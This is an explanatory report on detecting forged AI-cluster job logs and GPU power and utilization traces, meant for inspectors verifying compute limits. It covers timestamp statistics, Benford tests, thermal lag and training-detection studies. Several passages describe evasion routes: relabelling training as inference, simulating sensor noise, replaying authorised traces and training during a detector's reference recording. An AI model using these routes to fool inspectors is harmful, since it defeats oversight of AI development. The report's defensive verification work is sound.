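People think of run times in round numbers, such as ten minutes or an hour. They also have a reason to request too much time, since the scheduler stops a job that exceeds its request. The most common request is therefore typically the longest one allowed. At CTC, users requested the 18-hour maximum for 23.8% of jobs. If a program picked each request at random from the whole numbers of minutes up to 18 hours, the 20 most common values would cover only about 2% of the jobs in the log.

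The four logs agree partly because Tsafrir removed some jobs before counting. One user of the SDSC SP2, a machine at the San Diego Supercomputer Center, was the only person to request 204 of the 543 values in its log, and Tsafrir removed these requests. In the complete log from KTH, a Swedish university, it takes 41 values to cover 90% of jobs, because KTH allowed jobs to run for 4 hours on weekdays, 15 at night and 60 at weekends. Tsafrir kept only the jobs under the four-hour limit. All four machines were also general-purpose supercomputers, so the figure of about 20 values may not hold for an AI cluster. But Slurm users type their time limits in the same way, and inspectors could easily count the values in a site's earlier logs.

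Round time limits can also make genuine durations pile up just above round values. On the SDSC SP2, 4,291 of 73,496 jobs ran longer than they had requested, but Feitelson and colleagues found that only 463 exceeded their request by more than a minute. The other 3,828, or 5.2% of the log, ended within a minute after their limit, as job 48211 in the example log did when it exceeded 12 hours by 23 seconds. Timeouts were very rare at Helios, though, so the absence of pile-ups is suspicious only at a site where they used to occur.

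Some genuine rows record jobs that serve no computing purpose. The operators in Lablup's report started single-machine jobs on machines they distrusted, to keep training jobs off them. One machine spent 793 hours out of training while such jobs occupied it, which could look like hidden work or an invented entry in a job log. Software can also create regular patterns that look suspicious. Lablup's system waited about ten minutes before restarting a failed job, so the gaps between attempts were usually 10 or 11 minutes, and one job failed 30 times in a row.

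### Errors in genuine logs

Feitelson and colleagues checked 20 scheduler logs and found incomplete or inconsistent data, even though schedulers write their logs automatically. The table gives the highest rate of each defect in any one log.

| Defect | Log with the highest rate | Share of jobs |
|---|---|---|
| Start time missing | PIK IPLEX | 1.4% |
| End time missing | SHARCNET | 1.0% |
| End more than a minute before start | SDSC Datastar | 0.09% |
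| Duration over the requested time by more than a minute | LANL CM5 | 18% |
| More processors than requested | ANL Intrepid | 45% |
| Successful job with zero processor time | LANL CM5 | 18% |
| More processor time than the job's duration allows | OSC cluster | 34% |

Some of these defects have harmless explanations. Intrepid allocated processors in blocks of fixed sizes, so jobs often received more than they requested. Small negative times can arise when two machines' clocks disagree, which is why Feitelson and colleagues ignored differences of less than a minute. Other entries are wrong. Two logs from Lawrence Livermore contain jobs with a time limit of 4,294,967,294 seconds, or 136 years, probably because software stored −2 in a field that can't hold negative numbers. In SDSC Blue's log, activity peaks between evening and midnight and is lowest at 10 to 11 in the morning, probably because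 someone converted the times to the wrong time zone.

Genuine logs sometimes contain entries that people falsified for reasons unrelated to inspection. KTH's administrators occasionally entered a false submission time to move a job up the queue. Feitelson and colleagues found these entries by comparing the recorded submission time with the one in the job's identifier.

Comparing jobs with the size of the machine reveals further errors. Nearly all the logs have moments when the running jobs together hold more processors than the machine had. This can happen, for example, when a job's end is recorded a few seconds late, so that the job seems to overlap with the next one on the same processors. For the CTC log, Feitelson and colleagues first assumed that 430 processors were available to jobs, but the share in use never rose above about 78%. This suggested a true number of about 338, and old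 web pages about the machine pointed to 336. Inspectors could use the same comparison to check a developer's declared chip count.

Correcting an error in a log can change the evidence. The SDSC Paragon log lists a 1995 job as entering the queue at 13:59:38, starting earlier, at 13:04:08, and ending at 14:03:13. The job lasted 59 minutes if the submission time is wrong, but may have lasted less than four if the start time is wrong. Inspectors should therefore ask for the original log, any corrected version and a list of the corrections.

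An accurate log can also look fabricated. On a NASA machine, 56.8% of all jobs were the same short command, which administrators ran to check that the system was responding. On a new and unstable machine at Lawrence Livermore, 90% of 112,611 jobs failed, nearly all of them within five seconds. A search for copied rows would find thousands of matches in either log. Error messages, which machines record separately from the job log, can also repeat. Cui, Ranjan and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems*, found that chips on Delta, an AI cluster at the University of Illinois, often repeated the same message many times in quick succession. The researchers merged identical messages less than five seconds apart before counting errors.

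Rows can also be missing for innocent reasons. Most systems in the archive recorded a job only when it ended. If such a log stops at the end of a month, it omits every job still running, and the chips those jobs occupy appear idle. The gap could be large on a cluster like SAKURAONE, where some of the largest jobs ran for more than a week.

A log with no defects is worth questioning. Of the 20 logs, 19 had at least one of the kinds of defect that Feitelson and colleagues counted. The exception, from the NASA machine, had so few fields that only four of their 13 checks applied. A program that invents rows would normally calculate each end time from a start time and a duration, so its times would never be missing or contradictory.

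However, an honest operator may be able to explain why a log has so few defects. Someone may have cleaned it before handing it over, as the archive's maintainers do for about half of theirs. The scheduler may also be reliable. For example, the log of the Czech system MetaCentrum had only eight such defects in 103,656 jobs. All 20 logs date from 2012 or earlier, and newer software may make fewer mistakes. But the archive's maintainers never published the worst logs they received, so its data are relatively good.

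Defects don't prove that a log is genuine, since a forger can add them. A developer could also hide how long a few jobs ran by deleting their end times and blaming the software. Inspectors therefore need to know which jobs have defective entries as well as how many. In a log like SAKURAONE's, end times missing from 1% of jobs would be an unremarkable rate, but if all of those jobs were on 17 or more machines, they would account for about 22% of the cluster's chip-hours.

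## What patterns do genuine timestamps have?

The submission time reveals more about users' habits than the other two timestamps in each row of a job log, because a person or a script determines it. The start time depends on the other jobs in the queue. In *Instability in Parallel Job Scheduling Simulation*, Tsafrir and Feitelson simulated a San Diego supercomputer and found that shortening one 18-hour job by 30 seconds changed the start times of 2,024 later jobs, some by almost 60 hours.

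### Working days, holidays and maintenance

Users of the Helios clusters submitted the fewest jobs at night, and submissions also dipped at mealtimes, around noon and 6 p.m. However, Hu and colleagues found that the share of chips in use fell by only 5–8% between midnight and 8 a.m., because many daytime training jobs kept running overnight. A forger who made submissions and chip use fall by the same proportion would not reproduce this pattern.

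Other systems have a weaker rhythm. *The Workflow Trace Archive* (Versluis, Mathá and colleagues, 2019) compares the arrival of tasks (the parts of a larger computation) at several companies and laboratories. *IN2P3 Computing Center 2024 Workload Dataset* (2026) describes submissions at a French physics computing centre. The table compares their results with those for Helios.

| System | Year of data | When work arrives |
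|---|---|---|
| Two Sigma, an investment firm | 2016 | Rises around 7:00, falls from about 17:00 |
| Helios | 2020 | Lowest at night, with small dips at mealtimes |
| IN2P3 | 2024 | Somewhat more in office hours and on weekdays |
| Los Alamos National Laboratory | 2011–16 | Varies greatly between hours and between days |
| Google | 2011 | Nearly constant |
| Alibaba | 2018 | Nearly constant |

Versluis and colleagues suggest that jobs arrive steadily at Google and Alibaba because both companies serve customers around the world at all hours. The Alibaba data cover only eight days, so they are weak evidence about weekly cycles. A log with no working-day pattern is suspicious only if the site's earlier logs had one.

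Holidays are quiet at IN2P3, and a few days each year are unusually busy. A conference deadline or a product launch could cause such a peak, and an honest operator should be able to explain it. Hu and colleagues built a model that used holidays, the hour, the day of the week and recent use to forecast how many machines would be busy. Its error on one Helios cluster was about 3.6%. Inspectors could train a similar model on a site's earlier records and look for days that it predicts badly.

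Maintenance also leaves gaps in job timestamps. According to *Grid-Oriented Probabilistic Load Forecasting for AI Data Centers* (2026), MIT's TX-Gaia cluster emptied for about a day every two to five weeks in 2021, which is consistent with scheduled maintenance. An invented job with timestamps during a shutdown would contradict the operator's maintenance notices.

Clock changes can also help expose a forged log. TX-Gaia's chip readings used US Eastern time and differed from the scheduler's log by five hours until 14 March, when American clocks went forward. Local time skipped from 2:00 to 3:00 a.m. that day, so a log in local time can't contain a genuine job submitted at 2:30 a.m.

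Automatic jobs can produce a peak when people are asleep. Tsafrir and Feitelson's *Workload Flurries* compared five supercomputers, four of which were busiest during working hours. The fifth, the SDSC Paragon, had a much higher peak between 3:30 and 4:00 a.m., when the same 16 jobs ran every day, probably for system administration.

### Bursts

Jobs also cluster within the working day. Inspectors can measure this by counting the jobs submitted in each hour and dividing the variance of the counts by their mean. If jobs arrive independently at a constant rate, the counts follow a Poisson distribution, whose variance equals its mean, so the ratio is about 1. Bursts raise the ratio above 1, and evenly spaced jobs lower it below 1. The three invented logs below each average 24 jobs an hour.

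| Log | Jobs in each of eight hours | Variance | Variance ÷ mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent arrivals | 19, 27, 24, 31, 22, 18, 29, 22 | 21.7 | 0.9 |
| Bursts | 6, 11, 71, 38, 9, 4, 41, 12 | 565 | 23.5 |
| Too even | 23, 25, 24, 26, 22, 24, 25, 23 | 1.7 | 0.07 |

The p-value comes from multiplying the ratio by one less than the number of hours and comparing the result with the chi-square distribution for that many degrees of freedom. For the last log the result is 0.5, while the expected value for independent arrivals is 7. Independent arrivals would produce a value this low about once in 1,800 times. A program that wrote one job every 150 seconds would put exactly 24 in every hour, so the ratio would be zero.

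In a genuine log, the variance-to-mean ratio of hourly job counts should usually be well above 1, partly because of the daily cycle. Suppose a cluster receives an average of 36 jobs an hour for half the day and 12 for the other half. Even if jobs arrive independently at those rates, the mean is 24, the variance is 24 + 12² = 168, and the ratio is 7. Inspectors can remove this effect by comparing the same hour on different working days.

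Users also submit jobs in batches, which raises the ratio of variance to mean in hourly job counts. If an average of three independent batches of eight jobs arrive each hour, the mean is 24, the variance is 3 × 8² = 192, and the ratio is 8. If a forger scattered invented jobs at random through the working day, the ratio for any given hour of the day would be about 1, as expected when jobs arrive independently. That is probably too low for a real cluster.

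Nobody appears to have published this ratio for an AI cluster. The closest recent evidence concerns requests to models already running. *A Year in LLM Serving* (Nixon, Durbin and colleagues, 2026) analysed 6.12 billion requests to a company that runs language models for its customers. For most models, the gaps between requests varied more than they would if requests arrived independently, and busy periods tended to follow busy periods.

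This persistence gives inspectors a further check, because a forger could choose batch sizes that produce the right hourly ratio. The *Hurst exponent*, H, measures how long bursts persist. In an idealised series, the variance-to-mean ratio grows with the length T of the counting period in proportion to

T<sup>2H − 1</sup>

For independent arrivals, H is 0.5, so the ratio is the same for hourly and daily counts. Tsafrir and Feitelson estimated H at 0.65 to 0.77 for job arrivals on five supercomputers, after removing some exceptional surges. With those values, switching from hourly to daily counts would multiply the ratio by 2.5 to 5.6, ignoring the daily cycle. Batches placed at random would not reproduce this growth. But the pattern differs between sites. Versluis and colleagues found that bursts at Google and Alibaba were weak over short periods and strong over long ones, while those at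 Los Alamos were strongest over medium periods.

### Flurries

The surges that Tsafrir and Feitelson removed are called *flurries*. In a flurry, one user submits so many similar jobs in a limited time that they dominate the log. The researchers found flurries in all six long logs they examined. Weekly job counts rose to between two and ten times the average for a few days to several weeks. Four shorter logs, covering 3 to 11 months, had none. Even the long logs had stretches of several months without a flurry, so the absence of flurries from a few months of records isn't suspicious.

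The largest flurries were on the CM-5, a supercomputer at Los Alamos. Two users submitted 58% of its 123,058 jobs in 1995. In 1996, another user submitted 12,344 jobs that lasted about 10 seconds each and arrived about 12 seconds apart. These flurries made the two years look very different, but without them the distributions of job size, duration, memory use and gaps between jobs were similar. Inspectors should therefore compare logs both with and without their flurries, or they may mistake one user's experiment for a change in the whole cluster.

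A developer could explain why thousands of invented rows are so alike by calling them a flurry, but flurries usually consist of small or short jobs. The 1996 jobs ran on 128 processors each and used about 4,400 processor-hours in total, which the whole machine could supply in 4.3 hours. A similar flurry of invented jobs would account for only a fifth of the 21,504 chip-hours in the example of a forbidden week-long training job.

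### The seconds field

People who submit a job by hand rarely wait for a particular second, so the seconds in their submission times should be spread almost evenly from 0 to 59. But cron, the standard Linux tool for scheduling commands, starts commands on the minute, so the jobs it submits pile up at second 0 or just after. These expectations come from how people and cron work, not from published counts of the seconds in cluster logs.

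The chi-square test used for last digits also works for seconds. There are 60 possible values, so the expected count for each is a sixtieth of the total. If the seconds are evenly spread, the statistic averages 59 and exceeds 77.9 in 5% of cases. Inspectors need at least 300 jobs for each value to have an expected count of five.

A genuine log can easily fail a chi-squared test for uniform seconds. Suppose cron submits 5% of 6,000 jobs at second 0 and people submit the rest evenly across the minute. Second 0 will have about 395 jobs and every other second about 95, which gives a statistic of about 885 even without random variation. Inspectors can leave out second 0 and test the other 59 values, for which the cutoff is 76.8. They should also count an array of 1,000 jobs submitted by one command as one event, because all those jobs may share a submission time.

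Which version of the test works best depends on how the forger works. With 400 jobs, the ten-value test has a 97% chance of catching the earlier forger, who typed 0 and 5 too rarely. The 60-value test has only about a 64% chance, because it spreads the same evidence over more categories. It is more useful against forgers who favour particular seconds, such as 15, 30 and 45. Neither version would catch a program that chooses the seconds at random, but both would catch one that writes a job every 150 seconds, because its seconds would alternate between two values 30 apart.

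### Benford's law in the gaps between jobs

Researchers in network security have tested the gaps between events instead of the times themselves. *Benford's law behavior of Internet traffic* (Arshadi and Jahangir, 2014) studied the time between successive new connections over TCP, the protocol that carries much of the internet's traffic. In normal traffic, the leading digits of these gaps followed Benford's law, and the paper used departures from it to detect attacks. It linked this fit to earlier findings that such gaps have a Weibull distribution with a shape parameter below 1. *An empirical study on TCP flow interarrival time distribution* (Arshadi, 2017) found that the gaps in normal traffic fitted a Weibull distribution on networks of various sizes and uses.

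The shape matters because it controls how widely the gaps are spread. Cuff, Lewis and Miller (2014), in *The Weibull Distribution and Benford's Law*, derived an exact formula for the result. If a gap has shape γ and scale α, the fractional part z of its base-10 logarithm has the density

g(z) = 1 + 2 Σ Re[e<sup>−2πim(z − log<sub>10</sub> α)</sup> · Γ(1 + 2πim / (γ ln 10))], summed over m = 1, 2, 3, …

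Here Re means the real part of a complex number, and Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials beyond whole numbers. The 1 corresponds to Benford's law, and the sum is the departure from it. Changing the scale parameter only moves the peaks and troughs of the sum, while lowering the shape parameter shrinks them rapidly. The table gives the size of the departure for four values of the shape parameter. It also gives the variance-to-mean ratio of job counts over long periods, assuming the gaps are independent.

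| Shape of the gap distribution | Variance ÷ mean of job counts | Largest departure from a flat density |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5.0 | 0.2% |
| 0.7 | 2.1 | 2% |
| 1 (independent arrivals) | 1.0 | 11% |
| 2 | 0.27 | 74% |

Gaps between jobs that follow a Weibull distribution fit Benford's law well if the jobs come in bursts and badly if the jobs are spaced too evenly. Testing the leading digits of gaps is therefore largely another way to test for bursts. With roughly 2,600 gaps, or less than five days of records at 24 jobs an hour, a forger who placed jobs independently at a constant rate would fail the first-digit test about 80% of the time.

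To pass a Benford's law test, genuine gaps between job arrivals would need a smooth, wide distribution, such as a Weibull with a shape parameter well below 1. A lognormal distribution could also follow Benford's law if it were wide enough, and the gaps on the CM-5 fitted a lognormal once Tsafrir and Feitelson had removed the flurries. With the flurries included, a few gap lengths were extremely common. Timers that submit jobs at fixed intervals would cause the same problem.

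The clock must also be precise enough to measure the gaps between jobs. Zheng, Marthen and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Efficient HPC Systems for Agents*, recorded 7.09 million jobs in 26 days on a Harvard cluster, or about three per second on average. In a log that records whole seconds, most of those gaps would be zero and have no leading digit. Inspectors would therefore need to check that a site's earlier gaps followed Benford's law before using it to test suspect records. Even then, a program could pass the test by drawing false gaps from a Weibull distribution with a shape of 0.5, although its bursts wouldn't persist as genuine ones do.

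### Are AI agents erasing the human rhythm?

Zheng and colleagues set out to measure how AI agents use a cluster. The agents were coding assistants such as Claude Code and Codex, which can write programs, submit jobs and act on the results with little supervision. Between 7 July and 1 August 2026, users running agents made up 19.5% of the cluster's users but accounted for 55.8% of submitted jobs and 42.7% of GPU-hours. The agents kept working through nights and weekends, and they also worked faster than people:

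| Measurement | Agents | People |
|---|---|---|
| Median time to submit again after checking and editing | 16.3 minutes | 30.1 minutes |
| Share of resubmissions within ten minutes | 37.5% | 24.7% |
| Share of jobs cancelled | 10.3% | 2.3% |
| Share of jobs that finished within a minute | 32.7% | 9.3% |

Some of the difference may come from the users, since people who adopt agents may do different work from those who don't. The cluster also belongs to a university, and agents may submit a different share of the jobs on an AI company's cluster.

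No published hourly count appears to separate agents' submissions from people's, so agents' effect on the daily cycle is uncertain. For illustration, suppose people submit three times as many jobs per hour by day as by night, while agents submit at a constant rate. If agents account for 55.8% of jobs, the day-to-night ratio for the whole cluster falls from 3 to about 1.6. The working day would still be visible in a log with thousands of jobs, but a genuine log could look forged when compared with records from before agents arrived.

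On a cluster with many agents, job submissions might follow the ends of earlier jobs more closely than they follow office hours. An agent whose job ends at 3 a.m. can submit the next one within minutes, while a person would probably wait until morning. *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* (2026) describes an agent that ran experiments on a shared Slurm cluster. It typically edited its code in under a minute and submitted a job within seconds, then waited for the queue and the training run. *Athanor* (2026) describes a four-day campaign in which agents ran 500 jobs and spent 87% of their session time waiting for jobs.

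Other AI workloads still show human habits. Nixon and colleagues studied records of requests to running models from April 2025 to April 2026, and found that requests continued to peak on weekdays and fall overnight and at weekends. The gaps between each user's requests shortened towards early 2026, which the researchers suggest may be partly due to growing use of agents. But such requests may keep a daily rhythm even if the submission of research jobs loses it.

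The job log's user field doesn't distinguish agents from people, because agents submit jobs through their users' accounts. Zheng and colleagues identified agents by recording which programs were running on the machines where users log in. Inspectors could test the two groups separately only if the developer kept similar records and handed them over.

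## What can utilization and power traces show?

The timestamps in a job log show only when a job held its chips, while utilization traces contain evidence of what the chips were doing. Inspectors need to know whether a trace is genuine and, if it is, what kind of work it records. Most recent research is about identifying the kind of work.

### What a genuine trace looks like

Training a large model repeats one cycle, called an iteration, many thousands of times. In each iteration, the chips compute on their shares of the data, then exchange results, which uses less power. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) models this cycle as lasting about a second, with computing taking 55–80% of that time and power falling by roughly 30% during the exchange. The length of the cycle drifts because every chip must wait for the slowest one, so an overheating chip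 or a congested network link can slow the whole job for hours.

The drop can be much deeper than 30%. According to *EasyRider* (2026), large clusters may lose 80–95% of their load within a fraction of a second. But a chip training a model alone has no other chips to exchange results with, so its cycle is faint. Kimpson and colleagues found that the cycle changed a single A100's power draw by only a few watts out of about 370.

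Most traces have too few readings to show the cycle properly. Suppose an iteration lasts 1.05 seconds and a sensor takes an instantaneous reading every two seconds. Each reading then falls about a tenth of a cycle earlier than the one before, and the trace shows a false, slow wave that repeats every 21 seconds. This effect is called *aliasing*. *Fine-Grained Power and Energy Attribution on AMD GPU/APU-Based Exascale Nodes* (2026) lists it, along with delay and smoothing, among the ways a power sensor can distort the record of a chip's activity. If the sensor instead reports averages over one second, the cycle almost disappears. A genuine trace can show either result, so inspectors need to know how the sensor was set.

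Longer pauses are easier to see. Training software regularly saves a *checkpoint*, a copy of the model from which training can resume after a failure. *Reshaping Checkpoint-Induced Power Variations Through Inference Workload Scheduling* (2026) describes how synchronous checkpoints, which pause training, make power drop sharply and then quickly recover. Some software saves the checkpoint while training continues, so a training trace without these dips isn't necessarily false.

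Evaluation jobs leave the chip idle for long stretches. In one coding test at Acme, described in *Characterization of Large Language Model Development in the Datacenter*, the job spent 29.5% of its time loading the model and preparing data, and another 19.0% checking whether the programs the model had written worked. So the chip was running the model for only about half of the job. Utilization readings across Acme's two clusters were mostly near 0% or 100%.

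Sensors add their own errors. Yang, Adámek and Armour (2023), in *Part-time Power Measurements*, tested more than 70 NVIDIA chips and found that power readings could be wrong by about 5%, or more than 30 watts on a chip drawing 700. On the A100 and H100, the sensor measured power only 25% of the time. One program that ran the same computation four times produced readings from 80 to 200 watts, depending on when the sensor took its measurements. Rerunning a job therefore usually won't reproduce its trace exactly.

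Readings vary even under a steady load. *Instant GPU Efficiency Visibility at Fleet Scale* (2026) reports the clock speed of an H100 during continuous matrix multiplication, measured 1,000 times a second. The clock speed averaged 1,352 MHz with a standard deviation of 32 MHz, but ranged from 1,201 to 1,558 MHz. If the readings were independent and followed a bell curve, one as high as 1,558 MHz would occur about once in six months. A forger who added bell-shaped noise would therefore fail to reproduce the extremes, even with the right standard deviation.

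### How the readings constrain one another

The columns of a trace all describe the same chip, so a forger has to keep them consistent with each other. In *The Energy Cost of Execution-Idle in GPU Clusters*, Lei, Fernandez and colleagues (2026) recorded 756 chips at a university once a second for 31 days. One of them, an L40S, drew about 35 watts with no program loaded and about 110 watts with a program loaded but inactive. In jobs of at least two hours, the chips were inactive for 19.7% of the time that they had programs loaded. A trace that showed that L40S drawing a steady 35 watts with a model in memory would need an explanation.

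Some combinations that look wrong are normal:

| Readings over several minutes | Could they be genuine? |
|---|---|
| Utilization 100%, power low | Yes, because a kernel can run constantly while doing little arithmetic |
| Utilization 0%, memory full, power well above idle | Yes, if a program is loaded but waiting |
| Utilization 0%, power near the maximum | Hardly, unless a sensor is faulty |
| Power constant, temperature falling steadily | Only if the cooling has changed |

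A single row in which utilization and power disagree is weak evidence of fabrication, because the two readings may cover different periods. *Characterization of Request and Token Energy Costs for LLM Inference Workloads* (2026) explains that NVIDIA's software averages power over one second, which can be longer than the period a utilization reading covers.

The same software keeps a running total of the energy each chip has used. A chip that averages 600 watts for ten minutes should add 360,000 joules to its total. If someone later halves the power readings, they will no longer match the total unless that person also changes every later value of the total until the counter is reset. The two figures won't match exactly even in a genuine trace, so inspectors should learn the usual difference from reference data.

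Temperature follows power with a delay, since a chip and its heat sink take time to warm and cool. In the simplest model, if power changes suddenly, the temperature after t seconds is

T(t) = T<sub>new</sub> + (T<sub>old</sub> − T<sub>new</sub>) · e<sup>−t/τ</sup>

where T<sub>old</sub> is the temperature before the change, T<sub>new</sub> is the temperature at which the chip will settle, and τ is a time constant that depends on the chip and its cooling. Suppose a chip settles at 65°C when it draws 650 watts and at 45°C when it draws 250, and that τ is 20 seconds. If power falls from 650 to 250 watts, the chip will be at about 57°C after 10 seconds, 52°C after 20 and 46°C after a minute. Real cooling is less simple, because the chip, the heat sink and the coolant respond at different speeds, but the temperature still depends on the power over the previous seconds or minutes.

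### What kind of work does a trace record?

Training differs from inference in ways that affect power. Inference needs only a forward pass, in which a chip runs the model on a piece of text. Training then adds a backward pass, which works out how each of the model's parameters should change, and an optimizer update, which changes them. The backward pass takes about twice as much arithmetic as the forward pass, so training uses about three times as much energy as inference on the same amount of text.

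Researchers have tried to recognise these differences with several kinds of sensor. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) used the readings that NVIDIA chips supply themselves. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (Gargiulo and Kulp, 2026) and *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) both used a current probe clamped around a chip's power cables. Kimpson, Baker and Graham simulated a power meter for a whole datacentre.

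| Study | Data | Readings per second | Result | Who controls the sensor? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and Tajdari | 1,404 runs on nine chip models | 1 | 98.2% accuracy in identifying training | The operator, but with hardware that prevents tampering |
| Gargiulo and Kulp | 1,610 five-second traces from one H200 | 10 million | 97% accuracy in separating training, inference and non-AI work | The verifier |
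| Kimpson | 23.4 hours from one H200 | 200,000 | At least 99.9% of training flagged | The verifier |
| Kimpson and colleagues | Simulated five-minute traces of a datacentre | 20 | At least 96% of training flagged | The verifier |

Only Rahman and Tajdari worked with ordinary utilization traces, using nine signals, including clock speed. They trained a *random forest*, a set of 400 decision trees that vote, to decide whether each 30-second stretch came from a training workload. Accuracy stayed above 99% when they tested the forest on a chip model left out of its training data.

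The forest wrongly flagged 3.06% of stretches that weren't training. A chip doing only permitted work has 2,880 such stretches a day, so it would set off about 88 false alarms. Inspectors would therefore have to judge a job on many stretches together. Even that may not be enough if the false alarms come mostly from a few unusual kinds of permitted work, because then a whole job could look like training.

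Gargiulo and Kulp's probe measured one signal in much greater detail. They recorded 17 language models and 25 kinds of non-AI work, and tested the detector on models it hadn't seen. The optimizer update was especially recognisable, because the speed of the chip's memory limits it and it draws less power than the rest of the iteration. Their 97% figure applies to the 930 ordinary traces. The other 680 traces recorded training they had deliberately disguised. Like Rahman and Tajdari, they also tested their detector on kinds of disguised training it hadn't seen. Across the two studies, the detection rate fell below 50% in the hardest cases.

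Kimpson's detector learned only what the declared work looked like, and flagged everything else. It caught all 188 episodes of undeclared training on the test day, with a median delay of three seconds. It was also in alarm 99.8% of the time during undeclared work unrelated to AI, so an alarm indicated that work was undeclared but not whether it was training.

It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work, but the chip was active for only 29 minutes of that time, so the false alarm rate during inference could be as high as six an hour. Even at one false alarm per chip every 8.8 hours, a cluster of 1,000 chips would produce more than 100 an hour.

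The detector's performance in the experiment also depended heavily on the reference data. When Kimpson used about four minutes of inference from one day as the reference, the detector flagged 29% of the same kind of work on other days. When the reference didn't include idle time, the detector was in alarm for almost all idle time. An operator could cause a worse failure by running training while the verifier recorded the reference, so that the detector missed training and raised no alarms on declared work. Kimpson recommends that verifiers witness the recording and later test the detector on work they know to be forbidden.

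### Finding the training cycle in a datacentre's power

A meter on a datacentre's power supply can't see individual chips, so Kimpson and colleagues looked for the training cycle in the total. They divided five minutes of power readings into 36 overlapping frames of 16 seconds and measured the strength of each frequency from 0.3 to 1.7 cycles per second. Their *Viterbi tracker* then finds the path through these frequencies that has the highest score:

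V = (1/N) · [Σ L(k<sub>j</sub>, j) − Σ |k<sub>j</sub> − k<sub>j−1</sub>|]

N is the number of frames and k<sub>j</sub> is the position of the chosen frequency in frame j, counted in steps of 0.0625 cycles per second. L is the logarithm of that frequency's strength relative to the median in the same frame. The path scores higher for strong frequencies and loses one point for every step it moves between frames. This lets it follow a drifting cycle but penalizes jumps between random peaks. The threshold is about 0.91, which 1% of simulated datacentres without a large training job exceeded.

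A simpler test for one fixed frequency detected 98% of training jobs when the cycle was steady. With a drift of 0.1 cycles per second, it detected only 59%, while the tracker still detected every job.

The tracker needs at least two readings a second, each averaged over no more than half a second. With one reading a second, it found only 33% of training jobs. A developer's ordinary traces would be useless for this method because their readings are usually several seconds apart (15 seconds at Acme).

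These results also come entirely from simulations. The training power model is based on published measurements, but the researchers wrote the inference model themselves and didn't compare it with real traces. Other regular activity can look like training. Large batches of inference may repeat in a similar cycle, and the A100's power management produced a fluctuation of 0.31–0.45 cycles per second.

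Power readings might also help set an upper limit on how much computing of any kind took place. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026), by the same three researchers, derives an upper limit on the amount of hidden computing consistent with a power trace. The limit is loose when an operator tries to hide work, but Kimpson notes that it becomes much tighter if the verifier can re-run the declared jobs.

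For job logs, these methods are most directly useful for exposing relabelling. If a job is logged as inference but its genuine trace looks like training, the label is probably wrong. The methods can't yet expose a forbidden training job relabelled as a permitted one, because both are training. They also can't show that a trace is genuine. Gargiulo and Kulp point out that an operator's software could report made-up readings or replay those of an authorised job, in which case even an accurate detector would identify permitted work that never took place.

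### Is the noise real?

Industrial inspectors have dealt with invented and copied readings before. In 1999, managers at Sellafield, a British nuclear site, learned that staff had falsified measurements of the diameter of fuel pellets. Workers admitted copying earlier data (European Parliament, 2000). The environmental news site edie reported that three lots of fuel sent to Japan had data sheets with too many similarities, each sheet listing about 600 measurements. The company accepted that some data sets were duplicates, but denied that the later discoveries were further falsification.

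The simplest false trace has too little noise. In *NoiSense*, Ahmed, Mathur and Ochoa (2017) studied 44 industrial sensors, most of which measured water level or flow. Tiny manufacturing differences gave each sensor its own noise pattern, and a program could identify the sensor from this pattern with 90–97% accuracy. A blocked or disconnected sensor that reports a constant value lacks this noise, and adding false values to a sensor's signal changes the noise. *Challenges and Opportunities in CPS Security* (2020) describes ten level sensors of the same model that could be told apart by their noise.

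Chips' power sensors may have similar fingerprints, but these studies didn't test them, and averaging or rounding could remove the detail. Inspectors can more easily check the amount of noise. Suppose that, in reference data, a chip's power under a steady load has a standard deviation of 12 watts, but in 30 readings from a suspect trace it is only 5. The test statistic is

(30 − 1) × 5² / 12² ≈ 5.0

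when 29 is expected. For independent readings that follow a bell curve, a value this low has a probability of about one in five million. But power readings taken close together tend to be similar. If the 30 readings contain only as much information as 10 independent ones, the probability is about one in 300.

A forger can also simulate the noise. *From Servers to Sites* (Wilkins, Kazhamiaka and Rajagopal, 2026) presents a program that learns from measured power traces and generates new ones for inference. It models how chips move between states, such as reading a prompt, writing an answer and waiting, and how power varies within each state. The program is meant to help engineers plan datacentres, but it shows that realistic power traces are feasible to simulate. Public data make this easier. *LLM-PowerTrace* (2026) contains labelled power traces of fine-tuning and inference, with ten readings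 a second. Forgers could imitate these traces, and inspectors could use them as reference data.

### Is the lag right?

A forger who simulates a power trace must also produce temperatures that match it. If the forger calculates each temperature from the power at the same moment, the chip in the earlier example will appear to cool by 20°C instantly when its power drops. If the forger takes the power from one job and the temperature from another, the two will be unrelated. Altering a real trace causes a similar problem. If the forger halves the power readings, for example, the recorded temperatures will be too high for the reported power.

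Engineers use a general version of this check in industrial plants. *A Nonlinear Incremental Approach for Replay Attack Detection* (2026) describes the common *chi-square detector*, which predicts each sensor reading from a model of the plant and measures how far the actual reading is from the prediction. For a chip, inspectors could fit the cooling formula to reference data, predict each temperature from the previous temperature and the power, and add up the squared errors. A total that is too large suggests that the temperature and power columns weren't recorded together, while one that is too small suggests that someone calculated the temperatures from the formula.

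The lag depends on the sensors as well as the chip. NVIDIA added two new types of power reading to its monitoring tool in 2023, so a software update or settings change partway through a genuine record could alter the smoothing, and therefore the apparent lag. So inspectors should compare traces from the same chip model, cooling system and software.

### How unlikely is a copied stretch?

*To Kill a Centrifuge* (Langner, 2013) describes a case of copied readings. The Stuxnet malware sabotaged uranium centrifuges at Natanz in Iran. In one of its two attacks, it recorded 21 seconds of normal sensor values and replayed them in a loop while pressure in the centrifuges rose. The operators' screens and alarms received only the old values. A search for repeated stretches would find such a loop quickly.

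The other attack changed the centrifuges' speed. The malware stopped the normal control program, so any screen showing the speed would have stayed at the last value. That wouldn't have looked odd, since the speed was normally constant. Memory use in a training trace can also stay constant for hours, so repeated memory readings aren't evidence of copying. Power readings keep changing, so they are more useful for detecting it.

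Suppose that two independent power readings agree one time in ten. The probability that 60 readings in a row, or two minutes of a trace with a reading every two seconds, match another stretch is

(1/10)<sup>60</sup> = 10<sup>−60</sup>

Inspectors would search for matches anywhere in the record, which makes a chance match more likely. One chip produces about 1.3 million readings in 30 days, so two matching stretches could start at about 840 billion pairs of positions. Even so, the expected number of chance matches is about 10<sup>−48</sup>.

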